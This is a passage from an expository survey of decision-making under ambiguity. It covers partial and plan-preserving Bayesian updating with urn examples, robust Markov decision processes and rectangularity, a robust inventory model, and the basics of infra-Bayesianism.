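
But the rule can also lead the agent to very strong conclusions from little evidence. In the urn example, a single draw convinces the agent that there are no yellow balls. Or suppose the agent knows nothing about a coin's bias and allows every distribution over biases strictly between 0 and 1. After seven heads in ten tosses, maximum-likelihood updating makes the agent certain that the probability of heads is exactly 0.7. Prior-by-prior updating leaves the agent with its original set of distributions, so it learns nothing. Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical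 Decisions* that prior-by-prior updating has this effect whenever the set contains every distribution over the possible states and the data could occur in every state.

Kovach proposes a compromise called partial Bayesian updating. The agent chooses a threshold $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and keeps a model $p$ after the news $E$ if

$$p(E)\;\ge\;\rho\,\max_{q\in C}q(E).$$

Setting $\rho=0$ gives prior-by-prior updating, and $\rho=1$ gives maximum-likelihood updating. The threshold may vary with the news, for instance because the agent trusts some sources less. In Siniscalchi's example, a threshold of only 0.05 is enough to make the agent follow the signal, because the signal then has at least a 0.79 chance of being right under every model the agent keeps.

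In the urn example, the highest probability of "not yellow" is 1, so the agent keeps the models with $1/3+\lambda\ge\rho$.

| Rule | Possible number of black balls | Black after "not yellow" | Red after "not yellow" | Agent breaks its plan if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0 to 60 | $0$ | $1/3$ | yellow pays 1 |
| Partial, $\rho=0.4$ | 6 to 60 | $1/6$ | $1/3$ | yellow pays 1 |
| Partial, $\rho=2/3$ | 30 to 60 | $1/2$ | $1/3$ | yellow pays nothing |
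| Maximum-likelihood | 60 | $2/3$ | $1/3$ | yellow pays nothing |

The agent switches from red to black when $\rho$ passes $1/2$. No threshold lets it keep both plans.

Cheng's own rule, relative maximum likelihood, shrinks the set instead of cutting part of it off. If $C^*$ contains the models that gave the news the highest probability, the agent updates every model of the form

$$\alpha p^*+(1-\alpha)q,\qquad p^*\in C^*,\ q\in C,$$

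where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. For the urn this produces the same sets as Kovach's rule, with $\rho=(1+2\alpha)/3$. In general the two rules differ. Kovach considers a set made up of three models and all their averages:

| Model | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_1$ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| $\pi_2$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $\pi_3$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

After "not yellow", relative maximum likelihood with $\alpha=1/2$ discards $\pi_2$, which assigned the news a probability of 0.8, but keeps the average of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$, which assigned it only 0.65. Partial updating, by contrast, never discards a model while keeping one that assigned the news a lower probability.

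The same set of priors shows that an intermediate rule need not lead to an intermediate choice. After "not yellow", both prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating leave the agent indifferent between red and blue. Partial updating with a threshold of $1/2$ discards $\pi_3$, which favoured blue, so red is then worth 0.3 and blue 0.25. If yellow pays nothing, the agent had planned to bet on blue but now switches to red.

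The order in which news arrives can also matter, because an agent that has discarded a model does not get it back. In another of Kovach's examples, four outcomes have probabilities $1/4$, $1/4-\beta$, $1/4+2\beta$ and $1/4-\beta$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and $1/8$. If an agent using maximum-likelihood updating learns in one step that the outcome is one of the first two, it gives each a probability of $1/2$. If it first learns only that the fourth outcome has not happened, it becomes certain that $\beta$ is $1/8$. When it then learns that the third has not happened either, it gives the first outcome a probability of $2/3$.

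Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes a more general rule in which the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and gives up those it is less sure of. Prior-by-prior, maximum-likelihood and partial updating are all special cases of this rule.

Conclusions about other people's behaviour can depend on which updating rule they use. Cheng examines a published scheme in which a sender influences a receiver by leaving it unclear how the sender's signals are generated. This scheme serves the sender better than any ordinary scheme if the receiver updates every model, but worse than the best ordinary one if the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood.

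### Keeping the models that support the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff let the choice of models depend on the plan. Suppose the agent has chosen plan $g$ and then learns $E$. It updates as follows:

1. It lists the available plans that yield the same as $g$ if $E$ does not happen. These are the only plans it could still switch to.
2. It finds the models in its set under which $g$ is at least as good as every plan on the list. These models support the plan.
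3. It picks one supporting model, $r$, and updates it by Bayes' rule.
4. It may also update and keep other models, as long as each values the rest of $g$ at least as highly as $r$ does.

This makes $r$ the worst of the remaining models for $g$. If $C_E$ is the set of updated models, then for any other plan $f$ on the list,

$$\min_{q\in C_E}EU_q(f)\;\le\;EU_r(f\mid E)\;\le\;EU_r(g\mid E)\;=\;\min_{q\in C_E}EU_q(g).$$

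The first inequality holds because $r$ is one of the remaining models, and the second because $r$ supports $g$. So $g$ is still at least as good as any alternative. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a supporting model always exists if the agent can randomise among its plans and every model gives $E$ positive probability.

In the urn example, a model supports the black plan if it makes black at least as likely as red, which requires $\lambda$ to be at least $1/3$. If yellow pays nothing and the agent has chosen the red plan, $\lambda$ must be at most $1/3$. The table shows what happens when the agent keeps as many models as the rule allows.

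| | Yellow pays 1 | Yellow pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | black | red |
| Number of black balls in the models kept | 30 to 60 | 0 to 30 |
| Black after "not yellow" | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Red after "not yellow" | $1/3$ | $1/2$ |

The agent now follows its plan in both problems and still makes both of Ellsberg's choices. When yellow pays 1, it keeps the same models that partial updating keeps with a threshold of $2/3$, but when yellow pays nothing, it keeps the opposite half of the set.

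The rule guarantees only that the chosen plan will remain one of the best. If the agent can toss a coin to choose its bet, the toss is also worth $1/2$ after "not yellow", so the agent is indifferent between the toss and black, although it strictly preferred the black plan in advance. The agent could avoid this indifference by discarding more models, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule of this kind can always preserve strict preferences for the plan or the agent's whole ranking of the available plans. They think the weaker guarantee is enough, because an agent can only go back on a plan it has chosen.

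In their follow-up, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, they extend the approach to the smooth ambiguity model, variational preferences and rules based on regret.

### Updating the least favourable model

Another way to find a model that supports the plan is to solve the version of Grünwald and Halpern's game in which Nature chooses before the news. An equilibrium of this game consists of a plan and a model such that the plan is best under that model and does no worse under any other model in the set. The plan is the worst-case planner's choice, and the model is called least favourable. The agent can update this model by Bayes' rule and then act like any agent with a single model, as Knox's agent in effect does.

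For Knox's agent, the least favourable urns held at least 30 black balls when yellow paid 1 and at most 30 when yellow paid nothing. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps these same urns.

They match because the chosen plan in both problems is worth the same under every model, so every supporting model is also a worst model for the plan. This is not always true. If yellow pays 1.2, for example, the black plan is worth $0.8-0.2\lambda$, which is lowest when there are no yellow balls. That urn is then the only worst model, but every urn with at least 30 black balls still supports the plan.

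A least favourable model need not be especially pessimistic. Grünwald and Halpern note that the best worst-case plan is often the one an agent would choose using a single maximum-entropy model, which spreads probability as evenly as the agent's information allows. For example, an urn with 30 balls of each colour is least favourable both when yellow pays 1 and when it pays nothing.

Lim and Park use least favourable models to study statistical decisions, such as whether to adopt a treatment after a trial. Statisticians often choose a rule in advance for turning data into decisions, and judge it by its worst-case loss or regret. Regret is how much worse the rule does than the best rule for the true state of the world. Lim and Park ask how a statistician must evaluate her options after seeing the data if she is to keep following such a rule.

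They prove that the rule's decision must be the best one for a Bayesian who holds the least favourable model and has updated it on the data, because the rule is already the best one under that model in advance and an agent with a single model never abandons its plan. Any method of choosing after seeing the data must therefore agree with this Bayesian's choice if it is to be consistent with the rule. The argument also covers regret, because the best achievable result in each state does not depend on which rule the statistician chooses.

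The theorem has three limitations. A problem can have several least favourable models, and which models these are depends on the available rules and on whether the statistician cares about loss or regret. The theorem also doesn't cover data that are impossible under the least favourable model. Most importantly, the statistician need not believe the model. Lim and Park suggest asking whether a reasonable person could believe what she would have to believe after seeing the data.

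Their main example, from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, fails this test badly. In a trial of two treatments, the older one succeeds for 550 people out of 1,000 and the newer one for 99 out of 100. The rule with the lowest worst-case regret amounts to subtracting failures from successes for each treatment and choosing the treatment with the larger result. The older treatment gets 100 and the newer one 98, so the rule recommends the older one. Under every least favourable model, the success rates differ by only about 0.023, but the observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019.

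The rule is meant for trials that assign people to treatments by tossing a fair coin, which would practically never split 1,100 people so unevenly. But Lim and Park find milder cases in real data, from an experiment on whether Saudi men would sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Some of the men first received accurate information about how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed up, and 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. The rule would withhold the information, since $7-23$ is less than $1-15$. Lim and Park find 18 such subgroups in which a conventional test favours giving the information, though only two of these results are significant at the 5 per cent level. The subgroups overlap and come from a much larger number of combinations, so some of the results may be due to chance.

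Lim and Park conclude that the statistician should first decide how she will judge her options after each possible set of data, for example by the worst case within a confidence region. She then averages these worst cases using a single distribution over the data. A rule chosen this way is consistent by construction, but she must specify how likely each set of data is, and she gives up the original worst-case guarantee.

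### Beliefs that depend on the problem

A drawback of plan-preserving updating is that two agents with the same evidence may end up with different beliefs. In the urn example, one agent thinks there are at least 30 black balls and the other thinks there are at most 30, only because yellow would have paid them different amounts. They could still agree if both believed there were exactly 30, which supports either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff show that a safe option can make this agreement impossible. Suppose that after "not yellow" each agent could also take a sure payment of 0.6. The best plan is still to bet on black if yellow pays 1 and on red if yellow pays nothing. But the first agent now has to believe there are at least 45 black balls to prefer black to the sure payment, and the second has to believe there are at most 20 to prefer red to it.

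Hanany and Klibanoff prove that for the agent to keep to its plan, its updated beliefs must depend on which alternatives it had, even when the plan and the news are the same. Suppose yellow pays 1 under either bet, and the only alternative to betting on black is a bolder bet that pays 3 on black and loses 1 on red. The agent plans to bet on black, which is worth $2/3$ in advance, while the bolder bet is worth $1/3$. If it then kept only models with at least 30 black balls, it would value the bolder bet at 1 or more after "not yellow" and switch to it. To keep to its plan, it must retain at least one model with 15 or fewer black balls.

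Hanany and Klibanoff defend this dependence partly with Machina's argument that ruled-out branches can still matter. They also describe it as rationalising the plan, since the agent keeps the beliefs that support what it decided to do. Like a resolute agent, this agent gets the full $2/3$ from the urn and never pays to avoid information.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives a different reason for treating the advance calculation as the benchmark. Suppose a policy's effect in one population is 2 or $-2$ with equal probability, and its effect in a second population may differ from this by up to 1. The agent is sure that the expected effect in the second population is 0, so a plan to adopt the policy there regardless of what a study of the first population finds is worth 0 under every model. If the study reveals the exact effect in the first population and the agent updates every model, the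 policy's worst-case value in the second population is 1 after the good result and $-3$ after the bad one, which averages to $-1$. None of the agent's models gives the policy an expected effect of $-1$, so choosing by the worst case after the study introduces beliefs that the agent did not hold.

This is a good argument against letting updated worst cases overrule the plan, but it does not show that the agent should believe whatever supports the plan. If the set of models records the agent's evidence about the urn, the payment for yellow should not change it, as Siniscalchi objected. If the set is only a device for choosing plans, the agent can select models after the news as freely as it selected the plan. The agent should then use the updated models only to carry out the plan.

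The difference matters when the agent meets an option it had not planned for. Suppose the agent that kept only models with at least 45 black balls is now offered a ticket that pays 1 on black, at a price of 0.59. Its worst-case value for the ticket is 0.6, so it buys, although its evidence still allows for an urn with no black balls. The agent has kept its plan by becoming less cautious about everything outside the plan. A resolute agent that keeps its whole set of models would refuse the ticket. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this selection of models by storing, alongside each model, what the plan would have earned on the branches that did not occur.

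## Worst-case planning in robust Markov decision processes

The urn problem has only two stages, so its whole decision tree is easy to draw. An agent that runs a warehouse or steers a robot may act thousands of times, and its tree is far too large to write down. Engineers and operations researchers usually describe such problems by the situations the agent can be in, rather than by its full history. The worst-case version of this description is the robust Markov decision process. It has its own theory of rectangular sets, which most of its algorithms rely on.

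### States, transitions and a set of models

A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. In each period the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, and collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies what the agent does after every history, and may include randomised choices. A stationary policy depends only on the current state.

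The agent values a policy $\pi$ by its expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward in the next period counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. When the agent knows $P$, it always has a best policy that is stationary, involves no randomising, and is best from every starting state.

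In the robust version, the agent knows only that $P$ belongs to a set $\mathcal P$, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P).$$

This is maxmin expected utility, with policies as plans and transition probabilities as models. A designer might build $\mathcal P$ by estimating each probability from past transitions and allowing a margin of error around it. If a set built this way has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true probabilities, the policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of earning at least its worst-case return.

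Satia and Lave wrote the first paper on these problems in 1973, but most of the literature dates from after 2005. That year, Iyengar published methods for solving the problems with one kind of rectangular set, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the methods to a broader kind in 2013.

### The robust Bellman equation

A set is s-rectangular if Nature can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices for other states. In symbols, $\mathcal P$ is a product of sets $\mathcal P_s$, one for each state. Nature's choices for different actions in the same state may still depend on each other. If Nature can also choose independently for each action, the set is sa-rectangular.

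The urn's set of models is neither s-rectangular nor sa-rectangular. The unknown number of black balls links the announcement to the bet because it affects both the probability of hearing "not yellow" and the chance of winning afterward. After "not yellow", it also links the two actions, because a change that lowers the chance of winning on red raises the chance of winning on black. The s-rectangular hull removes only the first link, so a coin toss between the two bets is still worth $1/2$ after "not yellow". The sa-rectangular hull removes both links, which lowers the value of the toss to $1/6$, just as counting the toss as another stage of the tree did.

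With an s-rectangular set, the agent can work with a single number $v(s)$ for each state, the best return it can guarantee from there. These numbers satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P_s(a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent can start with any guess for $v$, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less, so the guesses converge on the answer.

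An example adapted from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Julien Grand-Clément, shows the calculation. An agent stands before two doors and tries one in each period. Getting through the left door is worth 1 and getting through the right door is worth 2. The left door opens with probability $p$ and the right door with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the door stays shut, the agent tries again in the next period, with $\gamma=1/2$. Let $x$ be the probability that it tries the left door. Nature's best choice is always one of the extremes, $p=1$ or $p=0$, so the equation becomes

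$$v=\max_x\min\Big\{x+\tfrac12(1-x)v,\;\;2(1-x)+\tfrac12xv\Big\}.$$

Starting from $v=0$, the agent maximises the smaller of $x$ and $2(1-x)$, which gives $x=2/3$ and a new $v$ of $2/3$. Using $v=2/3$ gives $x=5/7$ and $v=17/21$, or about 0.810, and the next step gives $v\approx0.838$. The values converge to about 0.845, with $x=\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$. The agent tries the less valuable door nearly three quarters of the time because otherwise Nature would keep that door open and the valuable one shut.

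The best policy here has to randomise, and its probabilities are irrational even though every number in the problem is simple. Neither would happen with an sa-rectangular set. Nature could then shut whichever door the agent tried, which would make $v$ equal to 0. For sa-rectangular sets the equation reduces to

$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

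and the agent needs only to find the worst case for each action and take the best of these. This is quicker to compute, but more pessimistic.

If $\mathcal P$ is s-rectangular, closed and convex, the policy that solves the robust Bellman equation is stationary and, from every starting state, does at least as well in the worst case as any history-dependent policy. An agent that recalculates when it reaches a new state therefore solves the same equation and arrives at the same policy.

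### When two states share an unknown

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives another example, in which the set is not s-rectangular. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and only its first reward counts, so $\gamma=0$. One unknown number $p$, between 0 and 1, affects both states. In A, the sensible action has an expected reward of $1-p$ and the alternative always has a reward of $-1$. In B, a safe action always has a reward of 0 and a risky one has an expected reward of $2p-1$.

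The agent should take the sensible action in A, so it only has to decide what to do in B. The table gives each policy's expected reward before the agent learns where it starts, and the policy's worst case once the agent knows it is in B.

| Policy in B | In advance, if $p=0$ | In advance, if $p=1$ | Worst case in advance | Worst case once in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1/2$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
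| Even mix | $1/4$ | $1/4$ | $1/4$ | $-1/2$ |
| Risky | $0$ | $1/2$ | $0$ | $-1$ |

In advance, the agent plans to mix the two actions evenly in B. A high $p$ lowers its payoff in A but raises the payoff of the risky action in B, and the even mixture makes these effects cancel exactly. Once the agent is in B, what it would have earned in A no longer affects its choice, so it takes the safe action with certainty.

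As in the urn example, the agent changes its mind, but here its set of models stays the same. It knows that it has an even chance of starting in either state whatever $p$ is, so finding itself in B gives it no information about $p$. The announcement about the urn did carry information about $\lambda$, so one might blame that reversal on how the agent updated its models.

No policy in this example is best for every starting distribution, even if policies can depend on the agent's history. The s-rectangular hull makes the agent's plan agree with its later choices by giving each state its own $p$. The even mixture then has a worst-case value of $-1/4$ at the planning stage, so the agent plans to play safe and does so. It gives up a guaranteed $1/4$ to guard against models in which $p$ is 1 in A and 0 in B, even though it knows these models are impossible.

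### Nature chooses once

In the robust problem defined above, Nature picks one $P$ at the start and keeps to it. The agent can therefore learn about $P$ as it acts, and this may be very valuable.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, and the other to a bad state, with a reward of 0. After either state the agent returns to the choice, so it chooses in every other period. Nature has permanently fixed which action leads to which state, so there are only two possible models. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

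A stationary policy can do no better than toss a fair coin each time. Any other fixed mixture would earn less if Nature had made the less frequent action the good one. The coin toss guarantees

$$\frac12\times\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\approx2.37.$$

But the agent could toss a coin only for its first choice. If it reaches the good state, it repeats the same action forever, and otherwise it switches to the other one. Either way it knows the true model after one try, and it earns

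$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx4.29,$$

against about 4.74 for an agent that knew the right action from the beginning.

This set is s-rectangular, since all the uncertainty concerns one state, but it is not convex. Suppose we add the models between the two, so that one action leads to the good state with any fixed probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is $1/2$, both actions are equally good and every policy earns 2.37, so no policy can guarantee more. The stationary coin toss is therefore now among the best policies, as the theorem for convex sets implies.

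The learning policy is also among the best in the worst case. After its first try, it reaches the good state with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$ at each choice, which is never below $1/2$. It therefore earns at least 2.37 under every model, about 3.06 if $p$ is 0.8, and 4.29 if $p$ is 0 or 1. The coin toss earns 2.37 whatever $p$ is. An agent that looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer the learning policy, although it does better under every model except $p = 1/2$. A designer who solves the robust Bellman equation and uses the resulting stationary policy may therefore give up useful learning without any gain in safety.

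### Nature chooses at every step

If Nature can pick afresh from $\mathcal P$ in every period, knowing which action was good last time doesn't help the agent predict which will be good next time. In the two-model example, Nature could let the agent learn and then swap which action is good before every later choice. The learning policy would then be worth only 0.45, all from its first coin toss, while tossing a coin every time would still be worth 2.37.

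*Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that the result depends on what Nature knows when it chooses:

- If Nature knows the agent's current state but not its action, the agent should plan as though $\mathcal P$ were its s-rectangular hull.
- If Nature also knows the action, the agent should plan with the sa-rectangular hull.

In both cases the agent has a stationary optimal policy. These problems are easier to solve than the original one, even though Nature has more freedom, because the agent no longer has anything to learn. With the s-rectangular hull, the problem is a game in which the agent and Nature move at the same time, as in the stochastic games that Shapley introduced in 1953. With the sa-rectangular hull, they take turns and Nature moves second.

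The urn example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the agent plays the same game repeatedly, with the ball returned to the urn after each round. Yellow and a correct bet each pay 1, and each round counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, so a steady 1 per round would be worth 10 in total.

| When Nature chooses | Best policy after "not yellow" | Guarantee per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
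| Before the draw | Bet on black | $2/3$ | $6.67$ |
| After the announcement, before the agent picks a colour | Toss a coin | $1/2$ | $5$ |
| After the agent picks a colour | Bet on red | $1/3$ | $3.33$ |

The top row is the same whether Nature fills the urn once or refills it before every round. If the urn never changes, an agent could switch to red after many rounds without a black ball. This policy would do well if the urn had no black balls. A strict worst-case planner that commits to its policy at the start would still reject it, because an urn with 40 black balls could produce the same draws, and switching would then slightly reduce the agent's reward.

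Nature can also gain from changing its choice when it doesn't know the agent's current state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and an agent with no choice of actions receives 1 each time it stays where it is. Under one model it always goes to the first state, under the other it always goes to the second, and Nature may use either model or any mixture of them. The agent earns at least 4.99 if Nature has to keep to one mixture and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If Nature can choose again at each step, it alternates between the two models so that the agent always changes state and earns nothing.

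The right assumption depends on what the agent doesn't know. A fixed Nature suits unknowns that stay the same, such as the contents of an urn, the friction in a robot's joint or the effect of a drug. A Nature that chooses at every step suits conditions that change unpredictably, such as weather or an opponent's behaviour. Letting Nature see the agent's action before choosing makes sense if someone can react to what the agent does.

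Designers may choose the second assumption because it makes computation easier, even when the unknown is fixed. This removes the agent's reason to learn. It doesn't lower the guarantee for convex s-rectangular sets, since the best worst-case return is the same for both kinds of Nature, but it can lower the guarantee for sets that are not s-rectangular.

The difference also affects how s-rectangularity relates to Epstein and Schneider's theorem, which concerns histories instead of states. Their rectangular sets let Nature choose next-step probabilities independently at every history. If Nature's choice is fixed, an s-rectangular set allows independent choices for different states, but not for repeated visits to the same state. The two conditions coincide if Nature chooses anew at every step or if the agent can never visit a state twice.

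### Hardness without rectangularity

A designer could avoid the pessimism that a rectangular hull can add by keeping the original set, but the calculation would be harder. Even finding the worst case for a single given policy is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists widely believe that no fast method works for every set.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* adapts a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a question about worst cases. The problem asks whether, on a map of towns joined by one-way roads, some tour visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. In the worst-case version, a traveller has no decisions to make and receives 1 each time she is in her home town. Nature chooses the probabilities with which she takes each road, to make her visits home as rare as possible. Its one constraint is that, for every town, the probabilities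 of entering it from each of the others and of staying there must add up to 1.

This constraint forces Nature to spread the traveller's visits evenly over the towns she keeps returning to. With $n$ towns, the average time between visits home therefore cannot exceed $n$ periods. Because of discounting, the traveller's return is lowest when every gap is exactly $n$, and it then equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. With ten towns and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 1.54. Nature can reduce the return to this value only if the map has a tour, so anyone who could compute the worst case could solve the puzzle.

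The constraint makes the problem hard because it links the roads out of different towns. If Nature could choose for each town separately, finding its best choice would mean solving an ordinary Markov decision process, with Nature as the agent and transition probabilities as its actions. There are fast methods for doing this.

### Why rectangularity is hard to weaken

The robust Bellman equation finds a separate minimum for each state, so it gives the right answer for a non-rectangular set only if a single model can achieve all these minimums at once. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this condition simultaneous solvability. This condition fails in the example with states A and B, because the worst $p$ is 1 in A and 0 in B.

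For closed and convex sets, simultaneous solvability for every reward function is equivalent to s-rectangularity. If a set is missing some combination of its own parts, there is always a reward function for which exactly that combination would be the worst case. The robust Bellman equation then gives a value that no model in the set produces.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports a similar result about policies. Suppose there are at least two states and two actions, and the set is closed and convex. If, for every reward function and discount factor, some policy is best from every starting distribution, then the set must be s-rectangular. If the policy must also never randomise, the set must be sa-rectangular. In this sense, rectangularity is the weakest assumption that guarantees such a policy. A designer with one particular reward function in mind may still be able to use a non-rectangular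 set, because the results concern sets that have to work for every reward function.

The best-known attempt at a middle ground is r-rectangularity. Here the transition probabilities are mixtures of $r$ underlying distributions, or factors:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s').$$

The agent knows the weights $u_{sa}(i)$, while Nature chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set. For example, a disease might progress in a few unknown ways, and each treatment might expose a patient to a known mixture of them. One factor can affect many states, so the uncertainty set for the transition probabilities is usually not s-rectangular.

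Whether the Bellman equation works for such a set depends on the rewards. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst-case value of an action is

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,\min_{w_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')v(s').$$

The minimum for each factor is the same whatever the state and action, so one choice of factors is worst everywhere. If the reward also depends on the next state, a factor that is bad for one action may be good for another, so there may be no single choice that is worst for both. Replacing each reward with its average over the next states, as one could in an ordinary Markov decision process, does not help because the average depends on the unknown probabilities.

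In a simple prediction task, a policy that uses past observations can guarantee more than any stationary policy. There are two states, and the next state is the first with an unknown probability $p$, whatever the agent does. The agent bets on whether it will stay in its current state or move to the other. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on staying, 1 for a correct bet on moving, and $-1$ for a wrong bet. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the best stationary policy guarantees about $-3.33$. A policy that plays the same way for two periods and then bets on the state it reached after the first transition guarantees about $-2.66$. Learning improves the guarantee, even though the uncertainty set is convex, because both states share the same $p$.

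Grand-Clément and colleagues asked which sets work with the Bellman equation when rewards don't depend on the next state. They found several new kinds that are not rectangular, and proved that each of these sets has a rectangular equivalent, which gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value and leads to the same solution. For r-rectangular sets, the equivalent is the rectangular hull.

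This undercuts the main reason for using such sets, which researchers introduced to make robust planning less pessimistic. If the Bellman equation still works after a designer rules out some combinations of models, then ruling them out has not changed how the agent values its policies. If it does change the value of some stationary policy, the designer has to give up the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that one can still use approximations or methods designed for a particular kind of set. But nearly all current algorithms for robust Markov decision processes depend on the equation.

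### A shop that reorders its stock

A problem can be free of reversals even if its set of models is not rectangular. In *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, Xin and Goldberg (2013) study a shop that orders stock in each period before it knows the demand. Holding unsold stock costs money, and unmet demand costs more. The shop knows the mean, variance and range of demand in each period, and that demand is independent across periods. It plans for the worst distribution that fits these facts.

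The shop can plan for the worst case in two ways. It can choose a policy for all periods at the start, against a Nature that fixes every period's demand distribution in advance. Or it can recalculate in each period, against a Nature that chooses the next distribution after seeing the remaining stock. The second Nature can make later demand depend on earlier demand, which the shop's assumptions rule out.

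In a single period where the shop has stock $x$ and mean demand is given, the worst distribution maximizes the average distance between demand and $x$. If the variance is also given, demand under this distribution either falls short of $x$ or exceeds it by the same amount. For example, if the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 50 and the shop has 100 units, the worst distribution makes demand 50 or 150 with equal probability. If the shop has 130 units, the worst distribution makes demand about 72 with probability 0.76 and about 188 with probability 0.24.

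The worst distribution thus depends on the stock. If Nature must choose in advance, it has to use one distribution for every amount that may be left over, but if it waits, it can fit the distribution to the actual amount. In a two-period problem, this difference disappears if the shop never has more left over than it wants for the second period, because the shop then always orders up to the same level and Nature faces the same stock whatever happened before. The two calculations can disagree if a bad first period leaves the shop with too much stock.

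Xin and Goldberg find several kinds of behaviour in this model. In some cases no policy is best under both calculations, so the shop will want to abandon any policy that it judged best at the start. In others, only some of the initially best policies remain best after recalculation, so the shop can avoid a reversal by choosing one of those. In a third kind of case, every initially best policy remains best but the two calculations give different costs, so the shop keeps its policy and revises only the cost it expects.

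If the shop recalculates, it always has a best policy of ordering up to a target level in each period, but it may have no such policy if it plans everything at the start. These targets are easy to follow, so recalculating may suit a manager even where it is too pessimistic.

Shapiro found in 2012 that if the shop knows only the mean and range of demand, there is always a policy that is best under both calculations, and both give the same cost. The worst distribution in that case doesn't depend on the stock. If demand lies between 0 and 200 with a mean of 100, for example, the worst distribution makes it 0 or 200 with equal probability. Learning the variance rules out this distribution and makes the shop's worst-case estimates less extreme, but it also makes reversals possible.

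## Infra-Bayesianism, which keeps account of branches not taken

The worst-case planner abandons its plan for the urn because, once it is told "not yellow", it ignores what yellow would have paid under each model. In 2020 the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which the agent keeps a record of that amount. They wanted a consistent updating rule as part of a larger project to explain how an agent can learn about a world that it cannot model exactly.

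### Learning about a world too complex to model

An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete model of its environment, and shifts weight towards the ones that predict well. The strongest guarantees for this method assume that the true environment is on the list, an assumption called realizability. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb presents infra-Bayesianism as a response to cases where this assumption fails. The world contains the agent, and other people and machines at least as complex as the agent, so no model the agent can compute will describe all of it. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn that a Bayesian agent whose list omits the true environment can become confident of something false.

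An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. Suppose the agent is watching a long string of 0s and 1s, and one of its hypotheses is that every second digit is 0. This hypothesis is the set of all models in which that is true, whatever the other digits are. The agent can come to rely on the pattern without working out the rest of the string.

The agent scores a plan under each hypothesis by its worst model, then averages the scores using ordinary prior weights. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ and set of models $C_i$, the plan is worth

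$$V(f)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{p\in C_i}EU_p(f).$$

With one hypothesis this is the worst-case planner, and with one model in each set it is an ordinary Bayesian.

Kosoy uses the worst case because it gives a guarantee, which assuming the best case would not. The guarantee applies when the agent's hypotheses are learnable, which rules out worlds where a single early mistake does permanent damage that the agent could not have foreseen. If the agent is patient enough and the true world fits one of the hypotheses, the agent will do about as well as it could have guaranteed by knowing that hypothesis from the start, or better. The hypothesis has to be true, but it doesn't have to describe the world completely.

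### Does such an agent fear everything?

Some early readers of the theory worried that an infra-Bayesian agent would plan its day around the chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds, which people don't do. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Its prior can include a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. On this view, the agent is pessimistic only about things it has no way to learn.

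If the agent is doomed under some hypothesis no matter what it does, that hypothesis has no effect on its choices. Suppose the agent gives 95 per cent of its weight to an ordinary gambling problem and 5 per cent to a meteor that leaves it with nothing. Every plan then scores 0.95 times its value in the gambling problem, so the meteor doesn't change the ranking of plans.

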